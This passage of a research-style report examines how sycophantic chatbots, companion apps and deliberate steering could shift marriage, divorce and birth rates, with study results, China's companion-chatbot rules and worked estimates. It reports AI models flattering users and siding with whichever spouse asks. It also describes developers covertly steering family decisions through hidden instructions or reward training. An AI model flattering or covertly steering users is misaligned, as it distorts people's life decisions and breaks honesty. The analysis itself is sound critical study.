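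People who had talked to the sycophantic model expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Both effects were small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic model would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

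The effects were weaker when the other person was a romantic partner, so flattery from a chatbot may compete more with friends and relatives than with a spouse. That could still matter for single people, who often meet partners through friends.

In the same researchers' three-week trial, users of the sycophantic model became slightly less satisfied with their social lives, possibly because they felt the AI understood them almost as well as other people did. Participants using the neutral model felt that other people understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points on average. With the sycophantic model, the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

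The shift towards asking AI for advice was no stronger among people with weak social networks, so chatbots' influence may not be limited to people who are already isolated. Users spent as much time with other people as before, which is evidence that chatbots did not replace human company, at least over three weeks. People may eventually seek less human company if it becomes less rewarding, but no experiment has run long enough to test this.

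### What demographers expect

Two recent essays in the debate section of the *Vienna Yearbook of Population Research*, a demography journal, help readers judge how important companion chatbots are. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes four ways that AI could affect who has children over the next 20 years, but does not include companion chatbots among them.

AI could affect marriage and births through its effects on work. Unemployment and unstable jobs tend to lower birth rates, and Adserà cites research in which industrial robots in the United States reduced men's earnings prospects and made them less likely to marry. AI could do the same to other workers, but it could also raise the pay of people whose skills it complements. At home, it might save parents time. In a survey, 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK estimated on average that within a decade machines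 could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks, with a lower estimate for caring for others (28%) than for housework (44%).

AI could also make fertility treatment more successful, though perhaps mainly for couples who can afford it. Dating apps already use algorithms to suggest partners, and Adserà expects the algorithms to match people even more closely by education and class. In Germany, highly educated women who looked for partners online married at higher rates, partly because they could more easily find men who shared their views on marriage and equality. Algorithms also choose much of what people see online about the right age to have children or the cost of raising them.

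Adserà is mainly concerned with inequality between groups and does not predict whether AI will raise or lower births overall. Her essay also shows why it would be hard to attribute a fall in births to companion chatbots, because AI could have made young people's jobs less secure in the same years.

*Think about it all the time* (Rotkirch, 2026) approaches the subject through "reproductive cues", or signals from people's surroundings about whether it is a good time to have a child. A steady relationship and friends with babies encourage people to become parents, while loneliness and a lack of support discourage them. In Finnish surveys, about one in seven people said they first felt a strong longing for a baby when they were falling in love or in a steady relationship, and a similar share said they first felt it when a friend or relative had a child.

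Rotkirch argues that young adults increasingly take such cues from strangers and online platforms that have no stake in whether they start a family. By the same reasoning, a companion chatbot that led its user to see less of friends with babies could weaken the user's wish for children, even if it never mentioned them. It could also make the user feel in love. No one knows whether that feeling would make anyone long for a baby, and the user would still need to find another parent or a donor.

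## Deliberate steering and built-in leanings

Sycophancy pushes users in different directions, so much of its effect on the divorce rate could cancel out. A model that nudged everyone the same way could change the rate even if each nudge was slight. A developer might build in such a nudge, or a government might require one, and training can also leave a model with a leaning that nobody chose.

### A developer who wants more births

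Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote in 2022 that a collapsing birth rate was by far the biggest danger to civilization, according to Fortune (2024). In August 2025 he predicted on X that AI would overwhelm human emotions but still "*increase* the birth rate", adding "we're gonna program it that way", Futurism reports.

Musk was writing about AI in general, not companion chatbots, and he didn't explain what the programming would involve. xAI's own companions might have the opposite effect. Futurism's *If Elon Musk Is So Concerned About Falling Birthrates* calls him a hypocrite for releasing chatbot girlfriends and boyfriends that seem designed to reduce romance between people, though that effect is only a guess.

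Musk's post is evidence of what he wanted, but not of what xAI did. Researchers could test whether Grok favours having children by asking it and rival models the same questions, and repeating them after each update.

A developer could easily build a leaning into a model by adding a hidden instruction to the start of every conversation, or by training the model with rewards for answers that favour having children. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested eleven models and found that prompts could substantially shift their answers. A model with such a leaning wouldn't need to say anything false. If a couple asked whether to have a baby, it could describe the pleasures of family life at length and mention the cost of childcare in one line.

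However, changing a chatbot's answers is easier than changing the birth rate. Someone who has firmly decided against children is unlikely to have one because a chatbot recommended it. Deliberate steering would probably matter most to people who were undecided, or who wanted a child but kept putting it off.

### China's rules on companion chatbots

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other agencies issued rules on emotional relationships with chatbots. The rules took effect on 15 July and apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style, and offer continuing emotional interaction.

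Customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve that kind of interaction. App stores must check that companion apps have completed a safety assessment. The rules don't mention foreign companies, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says they probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

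Four provisions come closest to family life. The descriptions below follow the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Article | What companies may not do | Could it cover a push on family decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| 8(5) | Indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer | Yes, if a chatbot partner drew someone away from a spouse |
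| 8(6) | Use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests | Only if the advice was manipulative and the decision harmful |
| 10 | Aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause dependence | Only if the company designed the service to do so |
| 14 | Offer virtual partners or relatives to minors | Only for minors |

The rules therefore allow adults to have chatbot partners. UTS overstates them in summing up China's solution as "No more AI relationships".

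The largest companies did remove many of these partners. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two biggest AI apps, closed their user-built characters around 15 July, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. All three kept their general assistants, and ByteDance sent Doubao users to another of its apps, which still offers chat characters. Smaller companion apps also kept running.

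The loss was painful for some users. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when it disappeared, according to Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026).

The companies probably did not act out of fear of the fines, which are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The government's power to order a service to close is a much stronger threat.

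#### Are the rules about births?

None of the 32 articles mentions births, marriage rates or population size. The aims listed in Article 1 are the healthy development of these services, national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. CGTN (2026) reports that an official from the internet regulator spoke of concerns about mental well-being when the government published the rules.

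The link to births comes mainly from commentators and users. ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Wall Street Journal that regulators worry chatbots "could take people out of the marriage market". A 22-year-old designer in Chengdu told the Associated Press that the government bans any app that keeps women too busy to give birth. But the legal scholar Angela Zhang, interviewed for the same article, pointed to psychological harm in the United States. Chinese policy discussions often cite an American lawsuit against Character.AI over a user's suicide, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

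Another official document, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 from September 2025, does mention births. It warns that AI is "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education", as Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. The first version, a year earlier, had a similar line about fertility. The framework is not binding, but the internet regulator guided work on it, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

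So before officials wrote the rules on companions, they had considered that AI might change attitudes to having children. But the framework treats emotional dependence on chatbots as a separate risk from changing views on childbirth. Officials may well have written the rules partly because they wanted more births, but the published documents don't establish this.

Even if it was, the rules only restrict products that might keep people from forming relationships, and don't require any chatbot to recommend marriage or children. However, they require training data to fit "socialist core values", which a regulator could perhaps interpret to include a preference for family life. Training an assistant to meet such a demand would be a much more direct form of steering than closing a companion app.

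#### Laws elsewhere

American laws on companion chatbots would do little to stop a company from steering users' family decisions. California and New York require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users. According to Just Security, no American statute resembles China's general ban on making adults emotionally dependent.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to favour having children might count as deceptive, but a court would also have to decide that the resulting birth or marriage was a significant harm. An openly stated preference would be even harder to challenge.

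### Leanings that nobody chose

A model learns from text and then from ratings of its answers. If people mostly write about their marriages online when they are unhappy, the text may contain far more about marriages that ended than about ones that recovered. If the raters prefer advice that stresses independence, their ratings may strengthen a leaning toward separation. Other texts and raters could produce the opposite leaning, and the developer might not notice either one.

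Researchers audit models for such leanings by giving them the same problem many times and changing one detail. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) uses disputes between married couples. In one, a spouse insists that the other stay at home with the children, but the other wants the option to work. The researchers fill in men's, women's or gender-neutral names. If a model more often supports the spouse who wants to work when that spouse has a woman's name, the name must be the reason, because everything else is the same.

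Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, used this method to test advice from GPT-4 and other models on matters such as negotiating the price of a car. The advice was systematically worse for people with names common among women and racial minorities, and worst for names associated with Black women. The pattern held across 42 prompt templates. Giving the model a relevant number, such as a starting price, could counter it, but few questions about a marriage include such a number. Other details had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gap.

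Samway and colleagues found that models endorsed limits on human rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. An English-only audit could therefore miss a leaning that affects users in another country. The models also answered differently on a rating scale than in free text, so a model that rates divorce and couples therapy equally on a questionnaire might still favour one in conversation.

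Car prices and limits on rights are very different from a troubled marriage, and GPT-4 is now an old model. These audits make it plausible that models have unintended leanings about family life, but they don't show which way any such leanings go.

#### Testing for a leaning towards divorce

Swapping names has another limitation. A model that told every unhappy couple to divorce, whatever their names, would pass the test perfectly.

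To find out whether a model leans towards leaving or staying overall, researchers could describe the same marriage in two versions, one where the user is inclined to leave and one where the user is inclined to stay. A model that agrees with 80% of users in both versions is sycophantic but doesn't favour either choice. If it instead agrees with 80% of those who want to leave and only 60% of those who want to stay, it leans towards leaving.

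Measuring a small leaning would require many answers, because a model can respond differently each time it is asked the same question. If about half of the answers recommend separation, researchers need roughly 4,800 answers to each version to measure a difference with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. Another model could sort the answers, with people checking a sample.

A leaning can be appropriate. If the marriage in the test is violent, a good adviser should favour leaving. For an ordinary unhappy marriage, nobody knows what share of answers should recommend separation. Researchers can therefore compare a model with other models or with human advisers, but they can't say how far it is from the correct share.

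### One model and a million friends

Friends have leanings too, often stronger ones. They differ from one friend to another, however, and this makes a large difference to the total.

Suppose a million married people each ask a different friend whether to leave, and each friend is equally likely to raise or lower the person's chance of divorce by 5 percentage points. The friends change many individual decisions, but their effects nearly cancel out. For *N* friends, the typical net change is 0.05 × √*N* divorces, or about 50 more or fewer among a million people.

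Suppose all of them ask the same model instead, and it raises each person's chance of divorce by half a percentage point. That adds 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 divorces. The model has a tenth as much influence on each person as a friend does, but about 100 times as much effect on the total.

In reality, friends' opinions are not independent, because people in the same society share ideas about marriage. If friends on average lower the chance of divorce by 2 points, a neutral model that replaced them would still add 20,000 divorces. A model that raised the chance by half a point would add 25,000. In general, if *m* is the model's average effect on the chance of divorce and *h* is the average effect of the people it replaces, the number of divorces changes by *N*(*m* − *h*).

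Conversational AI can also change who divorces without changing the overall divorce rate. Suppose half of a million people live in religious towns, where friends lower the chance of divorce by 2 percentage points, and half live in cities, where friends raise it by 2 points. If everyone turned to a neutral model instead of their friends, there would be 10,000 more divorces in the towns and 10,000 fewer in the cities.

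Developers train the few widely used models on much of the same text, so the models may well lean in the same direction. If they do, their leanings won't cancel out as differences between friends could. A company can also change its model's advice for all its users with one update, while a society's views on divorce usually take years to shift.

### Would disclosure make steering acceptable?

Many governments already try openly to influence how many children people have, as in the family planning campaign in Burkina Faso. Someone who thinks low birth rates threaten pensions and the economy could argue that an assistant should encourage people to have children, as a health campaign encourages vaccination, as long as users know it is doing so.

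An assistant also cannot give personal advice without influencing people. It has to decide what to mention first and how much weight to give the cost of a child or the loneliness of living alone. A stated leaning may be better than one that neither the company nor the user has noticed, and some people would choose an assistant that has one. A devout couple might want marriage advice from an assistant that follows their church's teaching, just as they might go to a priest instead of a secular counsellor.

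One objection is that people disagree about the goal. The American academics Emily Klancher Merchant and Win Brown compared the push for more births to a "Ponzi scheme" that makes each new generation provide for the older ones. They argued that immigration and higher taxes on large incomes could support the pension system instead, according to Fortune (2024). Musk called them misanthropic. People who want to reduce births to protect the environment would face similar disagreement.

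Steering is also harder to justify when it mainly benefits people other than the person being steered. A campaign against smoking is mainly meant to help the smokers it addresses. An assistant that encourages a woman to have a baby to support the pension system is asking her to make a lifelong commitment for other people's benefit. This objection is weaker if she already wants a child, and many people have fewer children than they would like.

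Private advice is also harder to scrutinise than a public campaign. People who disagree with a campaign poster see the same message as everyone else and can answer it in public. An assistant can give each user the argument most likely to persuade them, in a conversation nobody else sees. Users who saw a notice saying "This assistant encourages family life" would know about the steering, but not what the assistant had left out of a particular answer.

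In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) contrasts two approaches to regulating relationships with chatbots. American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide how far the relationship goes and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's draft rules treated users as vulnerable and built social values into the design of the AI. Neither approach deals well with steering. If a company has secretly built a preference into the tool, the user's choice is less free than American law assumes. The Chinese approach can protect users from a company's values but gives them little protection from the government's.

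Disclosing that an assistant steers its users is necessary but not enough to justify the steering. Steering is easiest to defend when users have chosen it, can turn it off and still get accurate answers. Telling a couple who want a baby how fertility declines with age would help them carry out their own plans, and so would telling another couple how to avoid a pregnancy. Steering is much harder to defend when a woman asks a general-purpose assistant whether to leave a husband who frightens her, and it encourages her to stay because its developer or government wants fewer divorces. Disclosing that policy in the settings would not make the advice good.

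## From an effect on users to a change in national rates

A model whose advice favours divorce can raise a country's divorce rate only if enough married people ask it about leaving and enough of them act on the answer. Nobody knows either number. Earlier influences on family life are some guide, but conversational AI differs from them in ways that could make its effect larger or smaller.

### How AI differs from earlier influences

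| Feature | Earlier influences | Conversational AI | Likely effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | A typical novela had 60 to 80 million viewers | More than a billion users, but few ask about marriage or children | Smaller for advice, possibly larger for displacement |
| Repetition | Novelas ran night after night, but a papal visit lasted days | Some users return for months | Larger for regular users |
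| Trust | Many believers revered the pope or the patriarch | Most users have no such bond with an assistant | Probably smaller |
| Shared message | Most novela heroines had one child or none | Advice varies with the user's account | Smaller |
| Public visibility | People knew that their neighbours had watched or listened | Conversations are private | Smaller |
| Tailoring | Everyone got the same programme or speech | Advice can fit one person's marriage | Somewhat larger |
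| Who starts the exchange | The broadcaster or the Church | Usually the user | Larger for each person who asks, but fewer people get the advice |

The viewing figure comes from La Ferrara and colleagues. The last column is inference, because no study has compared AI's effect with that of a drama or a sermon on the same decision.

The argument that regular exposure makes an influence last rests mainly on two Brazilian cases. Births fell as soon as Globo's signal reached an area and stayed lower by a similar amount in later years. Bassi and Rasul found that the pope's ten-day visit in 1991 changed when women had children but not how many they had. Globo's novelas and a papal visit differ in many other ways, so the two cases are only a hint that repetition explains the difference.

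Good arguments may matter more to people's trust in an assistant than to their trust in a religious leader. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom took an AI's moral advice if it gave bad reasons. If trust does depend on arguments, it could grow as models get better at explaining their advice.

Chatbots' advice is also less uniform than the message of a television plot. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,400 requests for advice about romantic relationships. The grammatical form of a request did not consistently affect how sycophantic the answers were. Its perspective mattered more, and the gap between the original requests and versions with the perspective flipped widened in follow-up replies. A husband and wife who separately describe the same quarrel might therefore each be told that they have a point.

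Advice can also vary with language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared two ways of getting a model to advise people in different languages. In one example, both answers recommended raising a problem directly with a partner, but the rest of the advice differed.

The evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study of political persuasion in which tailoring mattered little compared with the choice of model and how developers had trained it. They also cite a study in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or politics were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

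A user who asks about leaving her husband is usually already considering it, so she may need less persuasion than a randomly chosen viewer of the novelas. But an assistant is unlikely to suggest divorce to someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet, whereas the novelas showed small families to millions of women who had not asked for advice.

AI could plausibly influence a person who asks it about a decision more than a novela influenced a viewer. But it will advise a much smaller share of the population than novelas reached, and its advice won't all favor the same choice.

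### The persuasion rate

The studies of earlier influences measured different behaviour in very different populations. Economists often put such results on one scale with the *persuasion rate*. This is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and would not have acted without it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*, calculate it as

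*f* = (*T* − *C*) / [*E* × (1 − *N*)]

Here *T* is the share of a campaign's target group who act, and *C* is the share of a comparison group who act. *E* is the share of the target group who received the message minus the share of the comparison group who did, and *N* is the share of people who would have acted with no message at all.

In one example, a mailing raises voter turnout in its target group by 1 percentage point. Only 10% of the group receives the mailing, and 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate among recipients who would not otherwise have voted is therefore 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20), or 50%.

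For the novelas, "acting" means not having a baby in a given year. Globo lowered the yearly chance of a birth by 0.5 percentage points, from about 9.4%, so *T* − *C* is 0.005 and 1 − *N* is 0.094. The uncertain part is *E*, the share of women who watched. If *E* is 41%, the average share of households that owned a television over the period the censuses covered, the persuasion rate is about 13%. If *E* is 81%, the share that owned one by 1991, the rate is about 7%. Both estimates assume that women watched only at home and that everyone with a television watched Globo.

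| Influence | Change in behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mailed reminders, US election of 1998 | Voting | 1.0% |
| Door-to-door canvassing, same election | Voting | 15.6% |
| Fox News on cable | Voting Republican | 11.6% |
| Globo's novelas | Not having a baby that year | Roughly 7–13% |
| Radio campaign in Burkina Faso | Not having a baby | At least 9% |
| Papal visit to Brazil | No longer intending to use contraception | At least 40% |
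| Papal visit to Brazil | Having a baby nine months later | Roughly 0.01% |

The first three rates come from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, and the rest are rough calculations from results described earlier. The Burkina Faso campaign reduced births by 9%, and its rate would be higher than 9% if some women never heard the campaign.

The two papal figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The first is a share of only those women who would otherwise have intended to use contraception. The second is a share of nearly all women, because fewer than 1 in 100 would have given birth in that month anyway. A 1.6% rise in births therefore means about one extra baby for every 8,000 women.

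For the same reason, the table does not show that novelas were a thousand times as persuasive as the pope. The two influences changed births by 5% and 1.6%. The persuasion rate is most useful for comparing influences that push the same behaviour in the same direction, such as two ways of getting people to vote. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate depends on the message and what its audience already believes, so the rate for novelas can't simply be applied to an assistant.

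*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the persuasion rate as the chance that someone who would not have acted without the message acts with it, and shows that the usual formula often overstates this rate.

Several of the other studies don't provide the numbers needed for the formula. The Brazilian divorce study measured how many women were divorced, not how many got divorced in a given year. The research on *16 and Pregnant* has no reliable estimate of *T* − *C*, and the iPhone study looked at a device that carried no particular message about children.

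The trial of GPT-4o by Luettgau and colleagues has no figure for *N*, the share of participants who would have done what GPT-4o suggested without the conversation. In the trial, 75.6% followed the advice, which would imply a persuasion rate of 19% if *N* were 70%, or 65% if *N* were 30%.

In the trial, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This net increase equals about 16% of the people who would have ignored advice given without those details. It measures the benefit of adding personal details, not the effect of getting advice from AI.

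### An estimate for divorce

A national estimate needs to count the people who never ask an assistant about the decision as well as those who do. For advice, the calculation is:

change in rate = share using AI × share of users who discuss the decision in a year × average change in probability × social multiplier

The average change in probability compares what users do with what the same people would have done without conversational AI. The social multiplier accounts for the effect of users' decisions on their friends and relatives, and is 1 if there is no such effect.

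Suppose that 15 in every 1,000 married women divorce each year, close to the American rate. The other numbers here are invented. If 30% of married women use AI, 5% of those users discuss leaving their husband with it in a year, and the conversation raises their chance of divorcing that year by 10 percentage points on average, the result is

0.30 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0015, or 1.5 extra divorces per 1,000 married women.

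The rate would rise from 15 to 16.5 per 1,000, or by 10%. If the average effect were 1 point instead of 10, the rate would rise by 0.15 per 1,000, or 1%.

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Extra divorces per 1,000 married women |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| 60% use AI, not 30% | 3.0 |
| 1% of users discuss leaving, not 5% | 0.3 |
| The average effect is 1 point, not 10 | 0.15 |
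| The average effect is −5 points | −0.75 |
| The social multiplier is 1.43, not 1 | 2.1 |

Since the formula multiplies the inputs, doubling any of them doubles the result. The average change in probability matters most because it is the least certain input and the only one that could turn an increase into a decrease.

Surveys can measure how many people use AI and give a rough upper limit on how many discuss divorce with it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey found that about 8% of American adults have turned to AI about family issues. In the example, 1.5% of married women discuss leaving (30% × 5%), which is less than a fifth of that figure and not obviously too high. AI companies could count such conversations more precisely. But as Anthropic acknowledges, transcripts contain little evidence of how people acted afterwards, so they can't be used to estimate the average change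 in probability.

The example counts only wives who ask. If husbands asked just as often, and usually in different marriages, the conversations would involve nearly 3% of couples, and the effect could be almost twice as large.

There is also a limit to how far an assistant could lower the divorce rate. In the example, 15 of every 1,000 married women discuss leaving. Suppose a fifth of them, 3 women, would have divorced that year without AI. Even if the assistant persuaded all 3 to stay, the divorce rate would fall only from 15 to 12 per 1,000. The assistant could raise the rate by more, because the other 12 women would have stayed married without it.

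The same inputs would change the birth rate by a smaller percentage, because births are much more common than divorces. An extra 1.5 births per 1,000 women would raise the American general fertility rate of 53.1 by about 3%.

#### Extra divorces or earlier ones?

The extra 1.5 divorces might also be a timing effect. If they would all have happened a year later without the assistant, the rate rises to 16.5 in the first year. In the second year, the assistant again brings 1.5 divorces forward, but 1.5 that would have happened then have already taken place, so the rate returns to 15. The rise would last only if people kept divorcing earlier and earlier, or if some of the marriages would never have ended in divorce without the assistant.

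### What a coin toss suggests about undecided people

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) describes an experiment that measured how much an outside push, in this case a coin toss, can change major decisions. People who were struggling with a decision visited a website, chose a question such as whether to break up with their partner, and tossed a virtual coin. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, and Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

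After two months, people were 16.7 percentage points more likely to have broken up if their coin toss came up for breaking up than if it came up for staying together (margin of error about 6 points). The gap for having a child was 19.5 points (margin of error about 9). Two months is too short for a pregnancy, so some people presumably counted a decision to try for a child as having one.

If a coin toss can do this without any argument, a persuasive assistant could conceivably have an average effect of 10 points. But the coin toss is probably a poor guide to an assistant's effect on the average user, for several reasons.

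The website attracted people who were undecided and willing to let a coin help them decide. Many people who ask an assistant about their marriage have mostly made up their minds, or only want to know how to have a difficult conversation. Levitt found that the coin had the least effect on people who had thought they were unlikely to make a change.

He also thinks his estimates of the coin's influence are probably upper bounds, because people who obeyed the coin seem to have been more likely to answer the surveys. Some participants had named a friend or relative who could report what they did. Judging by those reports on important decisions, about 86% of people who obeyed the coin answered the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who didn't.

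Most importantly for the national estimate, everyone in the experiment tossed a coin, so the 16.7 points are the difference between being told to leave and being told to stay, not between an instruction and none. If the two instructions had equal and opposite effects, each changed the chance of a breakup by only about 8 points. But one instruction may have had nearly all the effect.

Part of the coin's influence was on timing. Across all decisions, including minor ones such as going on a diet, the gap fell from 24.9 points after two months to 21.1 after six. For breakups it fell only from 16.7 to 15.7, so most of that effect lasted at least six months.

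### When opposite effects cancel

An assistant could change the outcome of many relationships without changing the total number of breakups, if it prevented as many as it caused. The same could happen if people decided whether to stay or leave by tossing a fair coin, since each outcome is equally likely.

With the invented inputs from the divorce example, 15,000 out of a million married women discuss leaving with an assistant in a year. Suppose the assistant raises the chance of divorce by 10 percentage points for half of them and lowers it by 10 points for the other half, who must have had at least a 10% chance of divorcing to begin with. Then 750 women divorce who would have stayed married, and 750 stay married who would have divorced. The assistant has changed the course of 1,500 marriages, but the divorce rate remains 15 per 1,000.

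If it instead pushes 55% of the women towards divorce and 45% towards staying, it causes 825 divorces and prevents 675, a net increase of 150, or 0.15 per 1,000. An assistant that raised every user's chance of divorce by 1 percentage point would also add 150 divorces. The national rate would be the same in both cases, although the first assistant would have changed the outcome of ten times as many marriages.

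The persuasion rate also doesn't capture effects that cancel out. If the assistant in a trial led as many people to divorce as it kept from divorcing, the same share would divorce with it as without it, so the formula would give a rate of zero.

Sycophantic models tend to agree with users who lean in opposite directions, so their effects on national rates are likely to partly cancel out, though there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. The models that Choi and colleagues tested became more likely to accept a user's premises as the conversation went on.

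Different models' advice may also lean the same way. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four models with the most popular comments on 11,565 posts in a Reddit relationship forum. In 153 of the posts, at least 70% of the substantial comments used language that favoured leaving. These posts included cases of abuse, infidelity and threats to someone's safety. The models recommended leaving about half as often as the top human comments did.

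The four models came from different companies (Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral), so this caution would not cancel out between users of different products. The models often identified the same warning signs as the Reddit users, but were more likely to respond with sympathy or suggest reflection than to tell the person to leave. The gap between the models and the commenters was wider when more commenters agreed, which is hard to explain by uncertainty about what was happening.

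These models wouldn't necessarily lower the divorce rate. Van Nuenen notes that Reddit's voting system rewards blunt and confident advice, so the forum is probably more extreme than most people's friends and relatives. If a user's sister would have been even more cautious than the model, talking to the model instead could make a divorce more likely. The study also used cheaper models, not the most advanced ones, and measured their advice mainly by counting words and phrases.

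Even if such caution did reduce divorces, that would not necessarily be an improvement. Some of the marriages that continued might be violent ones.

### Displacement without a conversation about marriage

A companion chatbot could lower the marriage rate even if nobody asked it about marriage. If a share *c* of unmarried people have a chatbot partner, and the chatbot lowers their yearly chance of marrying by a proportion *r*, the marriage rate falls by a fraction *c* × *r*. This assumes that they would otherwise have married as often as other unmarried people.

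Suppose 30 of every 1,000 unmarried women marry in a year, 10% of unmarried women have a chatbot partner, and having one lowers their chance of marrying by a quarter. All three numbers are invented. The marriage rate falls by 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%, from 30 to 29.25 per 1,000.

The fall would be smaller if chatbots mainly attracted people who were unlikely to marry anyway. If users would otherwise have married at half the average rate, the same one-quarter reduction in their marriage rate would lower the national rate by 1.25%.

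The long-term effect could also be smaller than the yearly one. In the earlier example, a chatbot lowered a single person's yearly chance of finding a lasting partner by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. After ten years, however, the share of users who had found a partner was only about a tenth lower than the share of other people who had. If 10% of single people used such chatbots, about 1% fewer people in the whole population would have found a partner after ten years.

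Displacement could still affect more people than advice does. In these examples, 10% of unmarried women have a chatbot partner, but only 1.5% of married women talk to an assistant about leaving their marriage. If chatbots mostly replace dating, their effects would also mostly be in the same direction, so they would cancel out less than the effects of sycophantic advice. If chatbots gave some users the confidence to date, *r* would be smaller or even negative.

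The change in behaviour is again the hardest input to estimate. If an hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of television, for example, the chance of marrying may not change.

In their disputed iPhone study, Myers and Hooper attribute a 3 to 5% fall in the American general fertility rate to the phone. If 10% of women of childbearing age used chatbots romantically, chatbots would have to reduce those women's births by 30% to lower the rate by even 3%, assuming the women would otherwise have had as many children as other women.

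## How the influence could be measured

To measure whether an assistant makes divorce more likely, researchers need to know what its users did afterwards and what they would have done without it. Chat logs show little about either, as Anthropic acknowledges. For example, a woman who writes that she is leaving her husband may still be married to him months later.

### Asking users what happened

Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they get guidance from Claude. An interviewer could ask a woman whether she left her husband, who else she talked to and what she was planning beforehand. The answers would at least give a rough idea of how often people act on the advice.

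Interviews lack a comparison group, because everyone interviewed has had the advice. People are also poor judges of what they would have done without it. After a divorce, someone may sincerely remember deciding to leave months earlier than she did. Those who took the advice may be more willing to talk about it, as Levitt found with people who followed the result of his coin toss.

If the assistant asked a woman thinking about leaving her partner "How likely are you to leave within a year?" before giving any advice, researchers would have a record of her plans that didn't depend on her memory. They still wouldn't know what she would have done if she had talked to her sister instead.

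### Trials inside a company

A company could randomly assign each user one of two versions of its assistant and later compare the groups' divorce rates. One version might ask how the user's spouse sees a quarrel before offering advice, while the other offers it straight away. The company could also withhold a feature, such as memory of past conversations, from randomly chosen users for a year.

Most users never ask about their marriage, so including them all would make the effect hard to detect. The company can instead assign everyone to a version in advance, keep the two versions identical until a user asks about leaving a partner, and compare only the users who ask. Since both groups had the same product until then, the users who ask should be alike on average across the two groups.

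Such a trial measures the difference between two versions of an assistant, not the effect of having one. If both versions raise the chance of divorce by 5 percentage points, the trial shows no difference. Users can also ask a rival chatbot the same question, which makes the groups more alike.

A version built for research may also differ from the real product. Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chat history after every conversation in their three-week trial, so their results exclude any effect that a chatbot's memory of a user might have.

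### Paying people to stop, or to start

Researchers without access to a company's systems can instead encourage randomly chosen people to increase or reduce their AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

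Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and reported more contact with people in person (by 0.18). They were still less lonely two weeks after the trial ended. These effects are small, but about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so AI may displace human company even among people who don't use it for company. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, though only 8% of the written comments mentioned this and 42% described little or no change.

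The trial also shows how hard it is to keep the groups comparable. Before the final survey, 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80, and the one-day group $5.71. Correcting for the dropouts gave similar results. The researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who value it most. Participants also knew what they had given up when they reported how lonely they felt.

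Two weeks is too short for marriages or births to change. A longer trial of the same kind could count dates and new relationships. Trials of companion chatbots also need time, because research cited by Guingrich and Graziano suggests that people need about a week of regular use to form a relationship with a chatbot.

Researchers can also encourage non-users to start using AI. Suppose they offer a free subscription to half of a large group of married women who don't use AI, and the share who start using it is 10 percentage points higher in that half than in the other. A year later, 14.3 per 1,000 have divorced among those who got the offer and 14.2 among those who didn't. The difference of 0.1 comes from the tenth of the women who started using AI because of the offer, so the estimated effect on them is 0.1 / 0.10, or 1 extra divorce per 1,000.

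The calculation has to include everyone who was offered the free subscription, because women who accept it may differ from those who don't. The result applies only to people whom a free subscription can persuade to use the AI. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this kind of trial will become harder to run as the number of non-users shrinks.

### Linking a trial to official registers

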